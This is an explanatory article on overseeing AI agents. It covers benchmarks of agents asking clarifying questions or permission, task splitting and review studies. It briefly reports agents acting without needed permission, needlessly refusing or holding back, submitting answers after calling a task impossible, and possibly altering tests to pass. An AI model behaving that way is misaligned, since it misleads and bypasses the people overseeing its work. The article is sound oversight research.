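| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

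According to Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the test's public leaderboard, the instructions told the models that a knowledgeable person was available and that they should use the tool to ask about anything they couldn't work out. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models did worse on software because they have learned so many common programming patterns that they fill a gap with the usual solution, while an unfamiliar business term in a database is easier to recognise as a gap.

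The fall looks so steep partly because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers in the database tasks, which have four each on average. If it finds each blocker independently, it would find all four in about 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts about 36% of the time. It actually passed 39% of the tasks. The same rough calculation fails for GPT-5.4, predicting that it would pass fewer than 1% of the database tasks when it passed 17%. That model probably found all the blockers in some tasks and few or none in others. Still, a 39% pass rate doesn't mean that a model misses most of the blockers.

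Ask-F1 also doesn't account for the time taken up by questions and mistakes. On the software tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex had a higher Ask-F1 than Claude but passed far fewer tasks. It asked 1.5 questions per task, while Claude asked 4.7. The recall figures imply that Claude's extra questions found about 0.4 more blockers per task, or one more blocker for every eight extra questions. If each question takes five minutes, those eight take 40 minutes, which is worthwhile if missing a blocker loses a day but not if it loses half an hour.

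Newer models do better. On the paper's full leaderboard, GPT-5.5 passed 32% of the software tasks, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4. Its recall on those tasks was 55%, about double GPT-5.4's, and doubling recall makes an agent roughly 12 times as likely to find every blocker in an average software task. GPT-5.5 also had the best combined Ask-F1, at 53%. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 27% of all tasks and Opus 4.6 passed 24%, a difference well within Scale AI's reported margins of about five points.

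The models released since then have faced a somewhat easier benchmark. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) contains 100 tasks based on jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request, questions a simulated client, and then builds the software without further contact. A separate copy of the agent, starting from the same conversation, answers questions about what the client wants. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on those questions, and its software passed every test in 67 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0%, and its software passed every test in 63 tasks.

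These agents had instructions to clarify the important details before building anything, so the results show how well they ask when told to, but not whether they would have noticed the gaps unprompted. The results are still useful to a supervisor, who can request a round of questions in one sentence. This works best after the agent has looked at the files, as Li and colleagues allowed. The original Upwork conversations also suggest holding another round later. On average, clients disclosed 69% of the requirements missing from their first request in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest later.

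### Different ways of failing to ask

Trinh and colleagues had an AI model classify more than 3,600 failed runs to compare the model families. The GPT models mostly acted on a wrong assumption with no sign of doubt. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote a query using a column that, according to its background notes, didn't exist in the production database. Having the option to ask made little difference because these models seldom noticed that they were missing information.

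Gemini 3.1 Pro asked an average of 6.6 questions on each database task, and about two-thirds of them were irrelevant. The answers still helped it to act. Without the tool for asking questions, it often explored the database but never ran the query it needed. With the tool, it usually ran a query, though often a wrong one.

Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that a task was impossible and then submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues report this in 45% of its "alignment" failures, where the agent pursued the wrong goal or made something up, though that is only 9 of 20 runs. The agent had no way to ask for help in those runs, but it did much the same in 8 of 20 such failures when it could ask, so noticing a gap and acting on it seem to be separate skills.

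If an agent writes "the threshold is undefined" in its trace and carries on, a person or a simple program reading the trace can catch the problem. But when the trace contains only a confident wrong assumption, a reader must already know the right answer to catch it.

Trinh and colleagues describe these patterns as stable traits of each model family. But GPT-5.5's recall across all tasks was 53%, compared with 25% for GPT-5.4, so the tendency not to ask evidently changed between versions.

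### Training agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues tried to change the habit directly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. They trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, on 120 tasks from each domain and tested it on 30 others. Ask-F1 gives only one score at the end of a task, which is hard to learn from, so they divided the reward into parts. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that addressed a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the task, it also received a reward equal to the share of the blockers it had found.

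These rewards set a threshold for asking, much as *g* × *L* > *c* does. Based only on the points for each question, asking raises the model's expected reward if the question has more than a 25% chance of addressing a blocker. The final reward adds about 0.26 points per blocker in an average task, which lowers the threshold to about 15%. Asking therefore raises the expected reward even when five out of six questions would be irrelevant. A company whose supervisors are expensive to interrupt would want a larger penalty.

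After training, the model's precision, recall and pass rate all rose on the test tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect what it can't resolve. The transfer between task types supports this conclusion, but every task in HiL-Bench contains at least three blockers, so a model could also improve by learning that there is always something to ask about. Tasks with nothing missing would better test whether it had learned when not to ask.

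Agents that ask for help also have to judge when to stop asking. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained models to question simulated users about requests with details removed. When the test set the number of questions to match the number of missing details, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the lost value and the trained ones 76% to 78%. When the trained models could choose when to stop, they stopped too early and missed information. A supervisor doesn't know how many details are missing, so can't match the number exactly, but could ask whether an agent has more questions when it stops.

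### Needless questions

Some agents ask for help when they don't need it. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied five small open models on very simple office tasks. The agent sees a one-line request and three items, and must either act on one item or ask a question. When told to send the draft addressed to Sam, the agent often asks which draft, even though only one is addressed to Sam. Four of the models asked a question on 82% to 93% of unambiguous requests. The fifth, Microsoft's Phi-4, did so on about 36%.

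The high figures partly reflect how the researchers chose the models. Their method needed models that sometimes asked needlessly and sometimes acted, and only 5 of 13 candidates qualified. Of those they rejected, three always asked a question, while Phi-3-mini acted without asking on 99% of ambiguous requests. So small models can ask far too often or far too rarely, and the study doesn't show that large commercial agents ask too much.

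These agents had a fixed rule in place of a human supervisor. The rule had access to the right answer and determined when a supervisor would have stepped in. Two people then labelled samples of 60 cases to check the rule. The independent annotator's agreement with it was 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and 0.92 in a second sample. Three of that annotator's labels were typing errors, and agreement before the correction was 0.79. The other annotator, the paper's first author, agreed with the rule at 0.93 in a sample where the case names gave away the right answer, although he said he had not noticed. The checks support the rule's definition of a needless question in this tiny office, but real requests are rarely so clear-cut.

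In three trials with Qwen2.5-3B, telling the agent not to ask unnecessary questions slightly increased how often the simulated supervisor had to step in. Measurements of the models' internal activity suggest why instructions may not be enough. In four of the five models, an internal signal correctly marked the request as unambiguous, but changing that signal had almost no effect on whether the model asked a question. In Phi-4, however, the needless questions coincided with internal uncertainty.

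Zavattari and colleagues then adjusted Qwen's internal activity when it was about to ask a question despite having registered the request as clear. Total failures fell from about 90 in 200 cases to about 20, although the model acted wrongly on slightly more ambiguous requests, rising from 5–8 per hundred to 8–11. Retraining was riskier. One version of gemma-2-2b, trained on the supervisor's corrections, stopped asking altogether and guessed on all 100 ambiguous requests, which would look like success if only needless questions were counted.

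Agents also had an unrelated fault. In 45% to 67% of cases, they asked a legitimate question, got the answer and asked again. In the two models the researchers tested further, this stopped completely once the software included the earlier question in the text the agent read. It's worth checking what text an agent receives before blaming the model.

### Asking with a statistical guarantee

Both faults depend on how sure an agent must be before it acts. In *Robots That Ask for Help*, Ren and colleagues (2023) proposed a statistical way to set that threshold for robots. Their method, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction, which replaces a single prediction with a set of plausible ones and bounds how often the set leaves out the right answer.

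Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model lists several possible actions and gives each a probability. KnowNo keeps every action whose probability is above a threshold. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks the person to choose.

Engineers set the threshold using past situations in which they know the right action. Suppose they have 99 such situations and want the set to include the right action at least 90% of the time. They list the probability that the model gave to the right action in each situation and take the tenth lowest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.15. In the kitchen, the model gives 0.48 to the plastic bowl, 0.40 to the metal one and less than 0.15 to everything else. Only the two bowls reach the threshold, so the robot asks which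 one to use. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", the model might have given it 0.90, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

The guarantee assumes that the new situation is the same sort as the 99 old ones. The probability the model gives to the new situation's right action is then equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The set leaves out the right action only if that probability is in the lowest ten places, which happens at most 10% of the time. When the set contains the right action, the robot either takes it, because it is the only one left, or asks a person, who can pick it. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on whole tasks, because ten steps that each had a separate 90% guarantee could all go right as little as 35% of the time if the errors were independent.

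This guarantee assumes that the person chooses correctly, the right action is on the list, and the robot can carry it out. It also assumes that the old and new situations are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information, as if someone had shuffled them together. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the guarantee is "marginal", meaning it holds on average over all situations. A robot could handle every common request correctly, fail on every rare one and still meet its 90% target.

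The guarantee doesn't limit how many questions the robot asks either. If the model often gives the right action a very low probability, the threshold drops, more wrong actions stay in the set, and the robot meets its target by asking for help constantly.

A coding agent fits these assumptions less well than a kitchen robot does. It rarely has a short list of possible actions, its earlier choices change what it sees next, and a new project may look nothing like the ones used for calibration. Later work on language models has mostly borrowed parts of the idea. *Conformal Information Pursuit* uses the size of the prediction set to measure uncertainty and choose the next question. Zavattari and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Padhi and colleagues that applies conformal prediction to an agent's internal signals at each step to steer it. Neither gives a supervisor of open-ended coding work the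 statistical guarantee that KnowNo offers for a robot choosing between two bowls.

### Asking for permission

An agent that knows every relevant fact may still need to ask for permission. If a user says "clean up the generated files in my downloads folder", moving a thumbnail to the trash is a fair reading, but permanently deleting it may not be. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 such scenarios and let them choose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act in 55% of the scenarios where human annotators would have stopped, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 20%. All ten models also held back in 19% to 29% of cases where the annotators would have gone ahead. The annotators were three computer-science students who often disagreed, so the exact rates matter less than the large differences between models.

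When Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into real tasks with simulated tools, every model asked for permission less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, and an agent that can choose its own action may sometimes find one that needs no permission. Even so, a supervisor can't learn how often an agent will check with them by asking it what it would do.

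Written rules helped much more. When a policy stated which actions needed approval, the three models Pochampally tested made the right choice at least 97% of the time. Those cases were simpler than most real work, but the result suggests that a supervisor who cares about certain actions should list them instead of relying on the agent's judgment.

Whether asking helps also depends on the reply. Pochampally answered every question the agents asked with "yes, go ahead". That worked for 117 of 120 simple requests for permission, but for only a third of the questions about timing. If an agent asks whether to send an email now or after the meeting, "yes" doesn't answer the question.

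## Splitting a task into sub-goals

A supervisor can settle many questions in advance by dividing a task into sub-goals, each with its own result, that she can assign and check separately. An agent given the single goal "Add refunds to the billing program" may work alone for an hour and return changes to a dozen files. If the supervisor asks for five smaller results instead, she can correct each one before the agent builds on it.

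### What a sub-goal contains

A usable sub-goal states the result wanted and supplies any context the agent can't find for itself. It also has an acceptance test, which is a check that shows whether the result is right, and a list of the sub-goals it depends on. If nobody could undo a step, the agent stops before taking it. The owner might divide the refund job like this:

| Result wanted | Context supplied | Acceptance test | Depends on |
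|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refund rules in plain words, with examples | The firm never refunds delivery charges | The owner agrees with the amount in every example | Nothing |
| 2. A separate record for each refund | Payments must still reject negative amounts | A $40 refund appears as a refund, and the old tests pass unaltered | 1 |
| 3. A refund button | Clerks often double-click | Two clicks on a test copy produce one refund | 2 |
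| 4. A monthly report that subtracts refunds | The accountant works from this report | Sales of $1,000 and a refund of $40 give $960 | 2 |
| 5. Refunds switched on for customers | The agent must stop before it uses the live payment service | The owner refunds $1 to her own card, and it arrives once | 3 and 4 |

Most of these tests require no knowledge of code. The office manager would find few errors by reading the agent's changes, but he can click a button twice and count the refunds, which would expose the double refund that the program's own tests missed. Only the refund record has to be checked by the developer, who can tell whether the agent altered an old test to make it pass. How a supervisor splits a task therefore partly determines who can check it.

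The dependencies show which parts can be done at the same time. Once the refund record exists, one agent can build the button while another changes the report. The dependencies also show what to recheck after a change, since changing the refund rules could affect all four later parts.

The plan should include the stop because the agent may not recognise the step that needs it. Magentic-UI has a safeguard called an action guard, for which developers label each type of action. Scrolling a page is never irreversible, uploading a file always is, and clicking a button may be. The system asks the user to approve every "always" action and has a language model decide whether the "maybe" ones need approval. Clicking a button to send a customer $400 is a "maybe" action, so the safeguard depends on that model's judgment. When Mozannar and colleagues tried the system with 12 people, six saw no need to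 approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while four said they did want to approve payments.

### Checking after each step

Long tasks have more chances to go wrong. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step goes wrong with probability *p*, and a check after each one catches and repairs a share *d* of the errors. The chance that the whole task comes out right is

(1 − *p* × (1 − *d*))^*n*.

If a task has ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time without checks. If a check after each step catches and repairs 80% of errors, each step ends up right 99% of the time, and the whole task succeeds about 90% of the time. If the checks catch and repair only 20% of errors, the task succeeds about 66% of the time, so checking every step achieves little when the checker misses most errors.

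If a failed job takes ten hours to sort out, the better checker saves about three hours on average, so each of the ten checks can take up to 18 minutes before checking uses more time than it saves. The weaker checker saves about 40 minutes, so the limit is four minutes per check.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, that one uncaught error ruins the task, and that checks never raise false alarms. Real errors often share a cause. An agent that misreads the refund rules may make mistakes in several steps of a job. For a given error rate, this clustering leaves more jobs with no errors, so the 60% is too pessimistic. But it also makes checks less useful, because a reviewer who missed the misreading in one step will probably miss it in the next.

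Fewer false alarms are needed to cancel the benefit of a weak checker. Someone who catches 20% of errors does no net good if they also spoil one correct step in 95. For someone who catches 80%, the break-even rate is about one in 24.

The formula gives the same result whenever the checks happen, so a reviewer who caught and repaired 80% of the errors at the end would also reach 90%. Early checks are still better because a small part is usually easier to check, which raises *d*, and because mistakes take less work to repair before anything else depends on them. If the owner finds a fault in the refund record straight away, the agent redoes only that part, but if she finds it after the agent has built the button and the report, the agent may have to redo all three.

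### Splitting the work by hand

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 13 of whom had at least seven years' programming experience. They split tasks into chunks that have few side effects and that they can test separately. One developer explained that the agent has little room for error when a function has a fixed input and output, but that when it has more to fill in, it has to make decisions without knowing the rest of the program. Another writes the central few lines when the agent's plan keeps missing the point, and leaves the rest to the agent.

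The developers found it hard to judge how much detail to give. One described a plan for a journey from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent writes code for exactly that route, but the developer wanted a setting for the length of the stop. An experienced colleague would probably have inferred this or asked. But spelling out everything a colleague would infer can take longer than writing the code, and the developers didn't always know in advance how much detail an agent would need.

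The developers rarely watched the agents work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this is because an agent finishes a small chunk quickly, so the developer can wait for the result. Some developers also found that correcting an agent halfway didn't get it back on track. One developer instead stops the agent, rewrites the request and starts again, which wastes much less time on a ten-minute chunk than on a three-hour task.

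When reviewing the result, many developers took shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, that passing tests proved the code was right, and that a quick look over the changes would reveal problems. They tended to trust the agent when they didn't know the subject. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit". Another insisted on reading and approving every line of serious work, because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how the code behaved.

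Relying on the plan undermines the purpose of splitting the task, since even a sensible plan shows only what the agent intended to do. A passing test is better evidence, but several developers pointed out that its value depends on how good the test is. If the agent wrote both the code and the test, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked for the same company as the researchers, and they mostly gave agents small tasks. The interviews show how experienced people say they work but don't measure how many errors they miss by taking shortcuts.

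### Editing a plan the agent has drafted

A supervisor can correct the agent's sub-goals instead of writing them. In Magentic-UI, a lead agent called the Orchestrator drafts the plan and assigns each step to a specialised agent, such as one that browses the web or one that writes code. It repeatedly checks whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still makes sense. If the plan has stopped working, the Orchestrator drafts a new one for the user to approve. The median plan had only two steps on three of the four sets of test tasks, so short web jobs often leave the user little to divide.

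*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) gives the user more control over the parts. Cocoa is a document editor for scientists in which each step of the plan is assigned to either the user or the agent. The user can run one step at a time or let the agent continue until it reaches one of the user's steps. Between steps, the user can edit the results, for example by removing irrelevant papers from a list before the agent summarises it. If the user changes a step so much that the later ones no longer make sense, Cocoa replaces them. The billing firm's owner could use such a system to assign herself the approval of the refund rules and the first live refund, and let the agent run everything in between.

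In a lab study, 16 researchers used Cocoa for one task from their own projects and a chat window with the same underlying agent for another. They rated Cocoa easier to steer (median 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the chat), and nobody rated it harder to steer. Ratings of usefulness didn't differ. The researchers changed the wording of 28 of the 86 steps and reassigned 15, so they kept most of what the agent proposed. Easier steering may have helped them avoid bad results without making good ones better. The study can't show which feature helped, because the chat differed from Cocoa in several ways.

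Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa for a week. In the lab, most had given the agent nearly every step, partly because they were short of time or curious about what it could do. During the week, they kept more steps for themselves, including deep reading, experiments and decisions about what was new in their research. They also treated finished steps as checkpoints. For example, one researcher kept a list of papers they knew to be relevant and reran only the step after it.

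### Do people improve the plan?

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested this with 248 online participants and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent planned and carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation. One group left everything to the agent, one could edit its plan, one could approve or correct each action, and one could do both. The table gives the share of tasks that ended correctly:

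| Task | Agent alone | Person edits plan | Person supervises actions | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two currency trades | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Weekday alarm | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Return flights | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

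The averages don't differ significantly, but people clearly affected the results of some tasks. In the currency task, the agent's plan put two trades in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always left out a trade. Participants who could edit the plan could have fixed this by splitting the step, but about nine in ten still ended with a wrong result. The plan for the Japan trip was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Editing the plan couldn't fix that, while supervising the agent's actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%.

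Editing a plan that was correct to begin with made it worse on average. Success fell most on the alarm task, from 95% to 75%, when people edited the plan and the agent carried it out alone. The condition for stepping in, *q* > *s* / (*r* + *s*), roughly indicates when such editing is worthwhile. Editing rescued about 10% of the currency tasks and spoiled about 6% of the flight bookings and 21% of the alarms. With that rescue rate, editing would help on average only if the agent alone failed more than 38% of the time, using the spoilage rate for flight bookings, or 68%, using the rate for alarms.

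He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, 80% and 89% trusted the currency plan, which never worked. Taking part in planning or execution didn't make people's trust more accurate overall, but it increased their mental workload. The measure of accuracy is somewhat harsh because it counts trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake. The researchers considered the credit card plan imperfect, but it led to the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened.

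These results are a weak guide to what an owner can add to her own project. The participants worked on tasks someone else had written, so they had no missing facts to supply, such as the rule about delivery charges. They earned only five pence extra for each good plan or correct result. GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, and newer agents may be less likely to lose a trade because of how someone laid out a list. Still, the study shows that letting people edit a plan doesn't reliably improve it, even when the flaw is visible.

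Mozannar and colleagues came closer to testing what human planning knowledge adds. They used 162 questions from GAIA, a test of general-purpose AI assistants that comes with human-written plans. Magentic-UI, running on GPT-4o, answered 30.3% of them correctly on its own. It answered 51.9% correctly when it could consult a simulated user, a second copy of GPT-4o that had the human-written plan. When the simulated user was a stronger model without the plan, the score rose only to 42.6%, which suggests that the plan's contents mattered.

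However, the comparison overstates what a supervisor's plan would add. The human plans often contained the answer, which a supervisor writing a plan in advance wouldn't have. The researchers told the simulated user not to reveal the answer, but it still did so in up to 6% of the tasks that Magentic-UI answered. In 18% of tasks, Magentic-UI produced no answer and the simulated user supplied the final one. If all those answers were right, they would account for 18 of the 21.6 percentage points gained.

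### Leaving the split to another AI

A person can also have an agent divide and supervise the work. *PILOT in the Loop* (AllSpark Team, 2026) describes a system called PILOT in which one agent supervises others. The supervising agent starts the workers and assigns each a task. While running, a worker can report progress and carry on, or ask a question and wait for the answer. The supervising agent can read part of a worker's trace, send guidance for its next turn, or abort its run.

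The supervising agent and the workers use the same language model, so the supervisor has no more knowledge than they do. But its context contains the goal and recent events without the error messages and dead ends that fill a worker's context, which should make it easier to detect when a worker has drifted from the goal.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 jobs that an agent carries out by typing commands, PILOT succeeded 71.6% of the time on average across two models, compared with 66.3% for Pi, the best single-agent system. PILOT came first in five of the six combinations of model and test. With either model, its lead over the best single agent on Terminal-Bench was about four jobs. These are the developers' own results, and the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of splitting the work from that of correcting it along the way.

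PILOT also saves procedures that worked so later workers can use them. Over 20 rounds of the same 89 jobs, the best success rate with one of the models rose from 66.3% to 80.9%. After each round, the benchmark's scores determined which saved procedures to keep. A billing firm has no such scores, so someone would have to judge which procedures to keep.

With such a system, the owner supervises the supervising agent. She no longer has to notice that a worker is looping, but she may never see how the task was split unless she asks. She still has to supply what neither agent can know. For example, if she hasn't mentioned delivery charges, the supervising agent can't correct a worker that refunds them. *PILOT in the Loop* compares the system with other AI systems, so its results don't show how well a person would oversee the supervising agent.

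### How a split goes wrong

When a sub-goal contains two jobs, it is easy to miss one, as the currency trades show. If the owner asks for "a refund button and an updated report" in a single step, the agent may build the button, pass the button's test and say the step is complete without updating the report. A separate acceptance test for each result makes the omission obvious.

Dependencies outside the plan are harder to spot. Suppose the billing program also emails customers who owe money. After a refund, an order may look unpaid, so the program asks the customer to pay again. No sub-goal covers these reminders, so each part can pass its test while the fault remains. Cocoa's automatic replanning wouldn't necessarily help, because it responds to changes in the plan, and this dependency isn't in it. The developer might think of the reminders, or the owner could ask the agent to list everything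 that reads payment records before the agent changes them.

Splitting can also lose context. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had seen an agent make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one elsewhere in the project. Another said that agents began doing things nobody had asked for after 30 minutes to an hour. Shorter runs reduce that drift, but an agent that starts afresh on each sub-goal has no record of what the previous one decided. The owner can add each decision to the agent's file of lasting rules, which a third developer called the most important asset. The agent that builds the refund report can then check how the previous agent stored the refunds.

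The whole system may fail even when every part passes its test. Suppose the refund button sends the number 40, meaning dollars, to a payment service that counts in cents, so the customer gets 40 cents instead of $40. Both tests still pass, because the button's test counts refunds and the record's test checks the amount in the firm's own files. The owner's $1 refund to her own card would expose the fault because it uses all the parts together.

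Each extra part adds another place for such a mismatch. Ten steps in a row have nine joins. If each join works 98% of the time and the checks on individual steps can't detect a bad join, the 90% success rate from careful checking falls to about 75%. The 98% figure is invented, but the example shows why a supervisor shouldn't keep dividing a task just because smaller parts are easier to check.

Finally, the supervisor may change their mind about what counts as a good result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes this in 12 people who used Magentic-UI. It quotes the same participants as the original Magentic-UI paper, so the two papers count as one study. Five participants made changes such as adding food to an order after seeing the menu, and three changed the format they had asked for. When a restaurant's website failed,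 one asked for a table comparing several restaurants instead. Magentic-UI didn't always take such changes into account, and four participants wanted to go back to a particular step, change it and continue from there.

More detailed planning wouldn't have prevented most of these changes. A supervisor can prepare for them by describing the next sub-goal in detail, leaving later ones in outline, and asking early for whatever is most likely to change their mind. The refund plan shows the owner a screen too late, in the third sub-goal. She may not realise until she sees it that clerks need to refund part of an order, after the agent has designed a record that may allow only full refunds. A rough drawing of the screen, delivered with the refund rules, would let her notice the need for partial refunds before the agent writes any code.

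## Checking an agent's finished work

An early drawing can show the owner that clerks need partial refunds, but someone still has to judge whether the finished feature works. Repairing a defect usually takes five steps: the reviewer decides to look beyond the checks supplied, picks a risk that matters for this task, produces evidence that would expose the error, reads the evidence correctly and repairs the fault. The chance *d* that a check finds and fixes an error is the product of the chances of completing each step. A reviewer who completes each step 90% of the time repairs only 59% of defects.

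### Where reviewers lose the defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to build six short functions each with a coding agent. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could hand the work over only once it had passed a set of basic checks, and participants were told that these checks didn't cover every requirement. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks, had a silent defect that passed the checks in two, and had a visible defect that failed them in the other two. Participants readily spotted the visible defects because the checks failed and a comment explained the problem.

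In one task, similar to the refund job, the agent had to work out what each member owed from approved charges, refunds and cancellations, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose this. But if a reviewer enters a $40 charge and a $40 refund, the faulty code gives a total of $40 instead of zero.

One of the 72 silent-defect cases had no recorded result. The table follows the other 71:

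| Step | Cases that got this far | Share of the previous step |
|---|---:|---:|
| The agent's code had a silent defect | 71 | |
| The reviewer looked beyond the basic checks | 65 | 92% |
| They examined a risk relevant to the task | 40 | 62% |
| They produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| They recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| They repaired it | 26 | 87% |

Participants repaired two more defects without a targeted test, at least one of them by reading the code. That makes 28 repairs in all, or 39%.

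Nearly all reviewers went beyond the basic checks, but many didn't examine a relevant risk. In 23 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, the reviewer made only generic checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its code. Telling people to check more would therefore have achieved little. If the reviewers in the six cases that relied on the basic checks had looked further and done as well as the rest, they would have repaired two or three more defects. If everyone who looked further had examined a relevant risk and been as successful as the reviewers who did, the number of repaired defects would have risen from 28 to about 42. The estimate of 42 is optimistic because people who pick the right risk are probably better at the later steps too.

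One participant reported assuming the code was correct because the test cases and basic checks had passed. Another reported noticing that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, as the task required, so they tested it themselves and the code failed.

In five cases, the reviewer produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it. Reviewers can easily miss such evidence if they haven't first worked out the right answer, since a total of $40 looks normal to someone who hasn't realised it should be zero. In another four cases, the reviewer recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

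These counts depend on how the researchers classified each participant's actions. Two of them independently labelled a sample of messages and test code and agreed on 75% of it. The logs also don't record what participants noticed while reading silently. The division between generic and relevant checks is therefore less exact than it looks in the table, though misclassification would have to be very common to account for a gap of 25 cases.

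### Some defects are much harder to find

The share of defects repaired varied widely between tasks, while confidence barely changed:

| What the code had to do | Silent defect | Repaired | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merged classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.1 |
| List who attended each class | Left people out of their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.1 |
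| Report each machine's latest status | Kept the first reading listed | 4 of 12 | 4.0 |
| Order a waiting list by earliest request | Kept a person's first listed request, even if another was earlier | 5 of 11 | 4.3 |
| Merge tags that differ only in capitals | Separated them again while sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.8 |
| Total the charges and refunds | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.5 |

The 39% is therefore an average over six defects, and a different six could have given a very different figure. The billing defect was probably easiest because most people know what a refund should do to a total. To find the timetable defect, a reviewer has to think of a class that starts exactly when another ends. The researchers hadn't expected such large differences between defects, which didn't appear in their pilot.

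### Confidence, effort and skill

In 79% of the cases where participants handed over code with a silent defect, they rated their certainty that it met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, mean confidence was 4.3 when they had repaired the defect and 4.1 when they hadn't, so their ratings were of very little help in judging whether the defect remained.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. The average was 4.1 for defects they repaired and 3.5 for those they didn't repair. Sixteen people repaired one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they repaired. The ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because some people call any check thorough. Finding a defect also gives people a reason to feel thorough, so the ratings may partly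 reflect whether they found the defect.

Reviewers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the defect and testing the repair, so the gap does not by itself show that slower reviewers find more defects. Tasks that took longer also didn't always have more repairs. Participants averaged 8.7 minutes on the timetable task and repaired one defect in 12, while on billing they averaged 6.1 minutes and repaired nine.

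Reviewers who repaired the defect spent about 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't. They may have been reading the code or thinking about what could go wrong. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably separate successful reviews from unsuccessful ones. A firm that judged reviewers by how busy they looked could reward the less careful ones.

Participants who rated their Python skill higher repaired more of the silent defects. Beginners repaired 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The direction is plausible, but the exact percentages could easily change in a larger group, because there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, who made two repairs in twelve tasks. Less experienced participants weren't correspondingly less confident, so they had little warning that they were missing more.

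Experience with AI agents was not associated with the number of defects people repaired. The study had 36 participants and could have missed a modest benefit, but it found no evidence that practice in delegating to agents makes up for weak Python skills.

### What a failure teaches

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They repaired 18 of 35 silent defects in the second round, up from 10 of 36 in the first. They looked beyond the basic checks about as often in both rounds (about 92% of the time in the first and 91% in the second), but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases in the second round, up from 31% in the first. They also examined relevant risks more often, although that increase was small enough to be due to chance.

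Every participant got both feedback and practice, so either may explain the improvement. One person said that failing a task they had felt sure about made them suspect a trap, so they checked more carefully afterwards. Suspicion made sense in this experiment because two-thirds of the agent's solutions were defective, but someone whose agent is nearly always right has less reason to stay suspicious.

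A visible failure seemed to have a shorter effect. When a silent defect came in the task right after a visible failure, participants repaired 12 of 24. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they repaired 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a single success may restore people's trust. This would fit automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, which also affects people in other professions.

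The evidence for this is weak. The 11 cases came from six people, all of whom did the tasks in the same order. Some tasks were much harder than others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but only two of the six tasks appeared in both groups. Across all participants, the repair rate was about 40% whether the silent defect came before or after the visible one. So a supervisor can reasonably take extra care after an agent fails, but shouldn't count on a failure to keep them alert for long.

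### Why long traces hide errors

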